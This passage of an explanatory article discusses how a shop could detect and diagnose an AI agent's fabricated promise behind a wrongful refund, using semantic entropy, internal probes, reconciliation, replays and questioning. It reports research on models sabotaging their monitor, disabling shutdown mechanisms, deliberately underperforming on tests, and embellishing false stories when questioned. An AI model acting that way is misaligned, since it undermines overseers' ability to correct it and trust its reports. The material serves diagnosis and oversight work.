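Suppose the shop asks its agent ten times what it offered the chair customer. If four answers are "30% back", three are "a replacement" and three are "nothing", the entropy is about 1.09, which suggests the agent is guessing. If all ten are "30% back", the entropy is zero. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method had an average AUC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for a version that didn't group answers by meaning.

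Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, and warned that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from those that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones.

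*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four small models. Repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of hallucinations, depending on the model and the questions. The gap in detection is partly circular, because the researchers used agreement between answers both to sort the errors and to detect them. When they used other measures of variation, the gap shrank but kept the same direction in all 12 comparisons.

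Those studies mostly asked models about general knowledge. An agent's false memory may be stable for the simpler reason that it is already in the context. Once the agent has written "customer was promised 30%" in its notes and reread them, all ten answers will probably repeat it. The entropy is then zero, as it would be for a real promise, so the false memory passes the test.

The shop could instead cut off the history just before the agent first mentioned the promise and sample several continuations from there. If the answers vary, the promise was probably a guess. But if they agree, that may only mean that 30% is the most plausible discount for a scratch, so the shop would still have to check its log.

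Rewording the question can expose some errors too. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that a differently worded question can correct from errors that recur however it is worded. It calls the recurring errors confabulations, but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary, so a shop that buys a confabulation detector should ask which kind of error it detects.

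Another option is to ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A different model could help with errors that come from one model's training, but it is unlikely to help if it reads the same false note.

### Signals inside the model

Probes can also detect signs of error in a model's internal activity. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect faulty tool calls, including correctly formatted calls with a wrong value. A refund tool's ordinary checks would accept many of these. Probes trained on some types of error also detected others, so developers may not need examples of every mistake in advance.

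The probes also raised many false alarms. For the largest models, a probe that caught 90% of faulty calls also flagged about 34% of correct ones. For models with about 8 billion parameters, the figure was 50% to 60%. The tests used short, clear requests and models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. A shop that rents a commercial model usually can't see the model's internal activity, so it would need the provider to run the probe.

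Probes also take little computation to run. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) describes a classifier that adds almost none because it uses activity the model has already produced while writing the call. If the classifier flagged a refund, the harness could hold it for an employee to review.

Researchers disagree about how well such methods handle errors that a model repeats confidently. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that most of these methods fail completely on such errors. Tan and colleagues found that probes got worse on repeated errors but still scored between 0.69 and 0.86, well above chance. Neither study tested false notes. When a false promise is in the context, a $72 refund is the correct response to what the model has read, so a probe may detect nothing unusual.

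### How many flags are right

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when the failure is rare. In an invented example, 10 of a shop's 10,000 chats contain a refund or other money action based on a promise that was never made. The shop can have a monitor read every chat, or it can reconcile only the 500 that led to a money action.

| | Monitor reads every chat | Reconciliation of money actions |
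|---|---|---|
| Chats checked | 10,000 | 500 |
| Failures among them | 10 | 10 |
| Failures caught | 80%, or 8 | 95%, or 9.5 on average |
| False alarms | 1% of 9,990, or about 100 | 2% of 490, or about 10 |
| Total flags | About 108 | About 19 |
| Flags that are right | 7% | 49% |

Reconciliation does better even though its false-alarm rate is twice as high, mainly because it excludes the 9,500 chats in which no money moved. If the monitor were run on only the other 500, it would raise about 13 flags, eight of them correct. A shop that can't yet reconcile its records could therefore improve its results a lot by running its monitor only on chats in which money moved.

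If checking each flag takes $1 worth of an employee's time, finding one real failure costs $13.50 with the monitor and about $2 with reconciliation. Finding a failure rarely gets the $72 back, so most of the benefit comes from correcting its cause before it affects more customers.

A probe with a 34% false-alarm rate would be much less useful here. If it caught nine of the ten failures among the 500 chats, it would raise about 176 flags, and only one in 20 would be right.

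The figures for reconciliation depend on good records. Suppose 100 of the 490 legitimate actions rest on promises, and staff recorded only 60 of those promises. The 40 unrecorded promises would all raise flags, and the share of correct flags would fall below a fifth. The example also assumes that every failure moves money, so it leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly told it had already paid.

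Anthropic faced a more extreme version of this problem in 2026, when it searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents in which a model had entered outside systems without permission. A simple scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

### Made up, forgotten or deliberate

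Once the shop has confirmed that a refund was wrong, it needs to know the cause, because the remedy depends on it. If the agent invented a promise, the remedy is a look-up before payment. If a message was lost, the shop needs a harness that keeps or retrieves such messages. *AI Deception* (2025) recommends addressing hallucination with better calibration and data, and deception with adversarial testing, causal analysis and governance.

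Four kinds of evidence help distinguish the causes. The "forgotten" column describes a case in which an employee had refused the customer a refund in a message that the agent could no longer read.

| Evidence | Made up | Forgotten | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the context held | Never any record of an offer | The refusal, until it dropped out | Evidence that there was no offer |
| The agent's reasoning | Treats the offer as real | Treats the offer as real | May note that there was no offer, then claim one |
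| Who gains over many errors | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern | Errors serve a goal of the agent |
| Replay with the missing fact restored | The agent usually stops paying | The agent usually stops paying | The agent often still pays |

The shop can check the context only if it saved the exact text the harness sent to the model at each step. A chat history isn't enough, because it includes messages that were no longer in the model's context.

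The reasoning is strong evidence when it contradicts the reply, as when the vending agent named four colleagues after writing that it had no names, but weaker evidence when the two agree. *Project Ariadne* (2026) made an agent start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate, and the agent still gave almost the same final answer, so its stated reasoning evidently hadn't determined the answer. The chair shop's agent might similarly write "we promised 30%" to justify a refund it would have paid anyway.

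Asking who gains from a falsehood can mislead too. *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulates agents working on long projects, tells its auditor to count a falsehood as deception only if there is a "plausible intent to mislead for advantage". But the simulation puts agents under pressure, and the researchers treat any falsehood related to that pressure as strategic. An honest mistake made under pressure could therefore count as deception.

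It is also hard to decide what counts as a gain for an agent. The chair refund costs the shop money, but a model trained to please people may have learned to produce this kind of error. *AI Deception* argues that indifference to the truth can function like deception if it consistently makes a model more popular with users.

### Replaying the conversation

A replay gives the best evidence of the four because it changes the agent's context and measures the effect. The shop loads the saved context from just before the false claim into a copy of its software, so that no real money moves. It runs the agent 20 times with that context unchanged and 20 times with an added search result confirming that nobody made an offer. If the agent pays in 17 of the first 20 runs and 1 of the second 20, the false premise probably caused the refund. If it pays in 17 runs of each set, something else caused it,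 perhaps a misread policy, a tendency to please or deception.

Liu and colleagues use the same idea to define the step responsible for an error. They replace a step with a correct one and let the run continue. The responsible step is the earliest whose correction makes the final result right:

t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t gives the right result

Either stopping the $72 payment or correcting the claim that the shop had promised 30% would fix the result. The claim is the responsible step because it came earlier. If it came from a false note that the agent wrote on Monday, the shop would need to go back to Monday's conversation.

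Researchers use similar experiments to investigate more serious behaviour. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it. This looks like sabotage, but the agent might only be confused, and the two causes need different fixes. The paper *Model Incrimination* provides six test environments in which models do something concerning and investigators try to find out why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, apparently to preserve themselves, but closer investigation showed that the cause was confusion.

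The results can still be disputed. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, researchers studied DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3, which had deliberately done badly on a test. They changed the models' instructions and concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained nearly all of this behavior. A reader strongly disagreed about o3 and pointed to more detailed experiments that had also varied the consequences for the model. A replay tests only the explanations that somebody thought of. If a shop restores the missing promise record and the refunds stop, it should still check whether other changes would stop them too.

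Replays also have technical limits. Anthropic notes that edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original situation, and that a model may continue a pattern from the unedited part of the transcript. The provider may have retired the model by the time the shop investigates.

Looking inside the model may not add much. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked investigating agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

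### Asking the agent why

The quickest way to investigate is to ask the agent why it paid, but its answer is also generated text and may contain a new fabrication. The vending agents in the Andon Labs transcripts added details to their stories when people questioned them. If the false promise is still in the chair shop agent's context, the agent will probably reply that it was keeping the promise. That reply would describe its reasoning accurately but wouldn't help anyone find the mistake.

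The wording of the question also matters. Anthropic found that a general question about what was going on often got a different answer from a pointed one. A manager who asks "Did you make that up?" may get an apology whether or not the promise was real.

Developers can train models to report their own misconduct more honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method that rewards a model's confession only for honesty, so admitting a violation never counts against it. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. However, VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* points out that a model can't confess to a hallucination it believes is true, and reports that confusion was the most common reason for failed confessions.

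Asking the agent which message contains the promise is more useful, because even if the agent invents a message number, an employee can look it up in the log.
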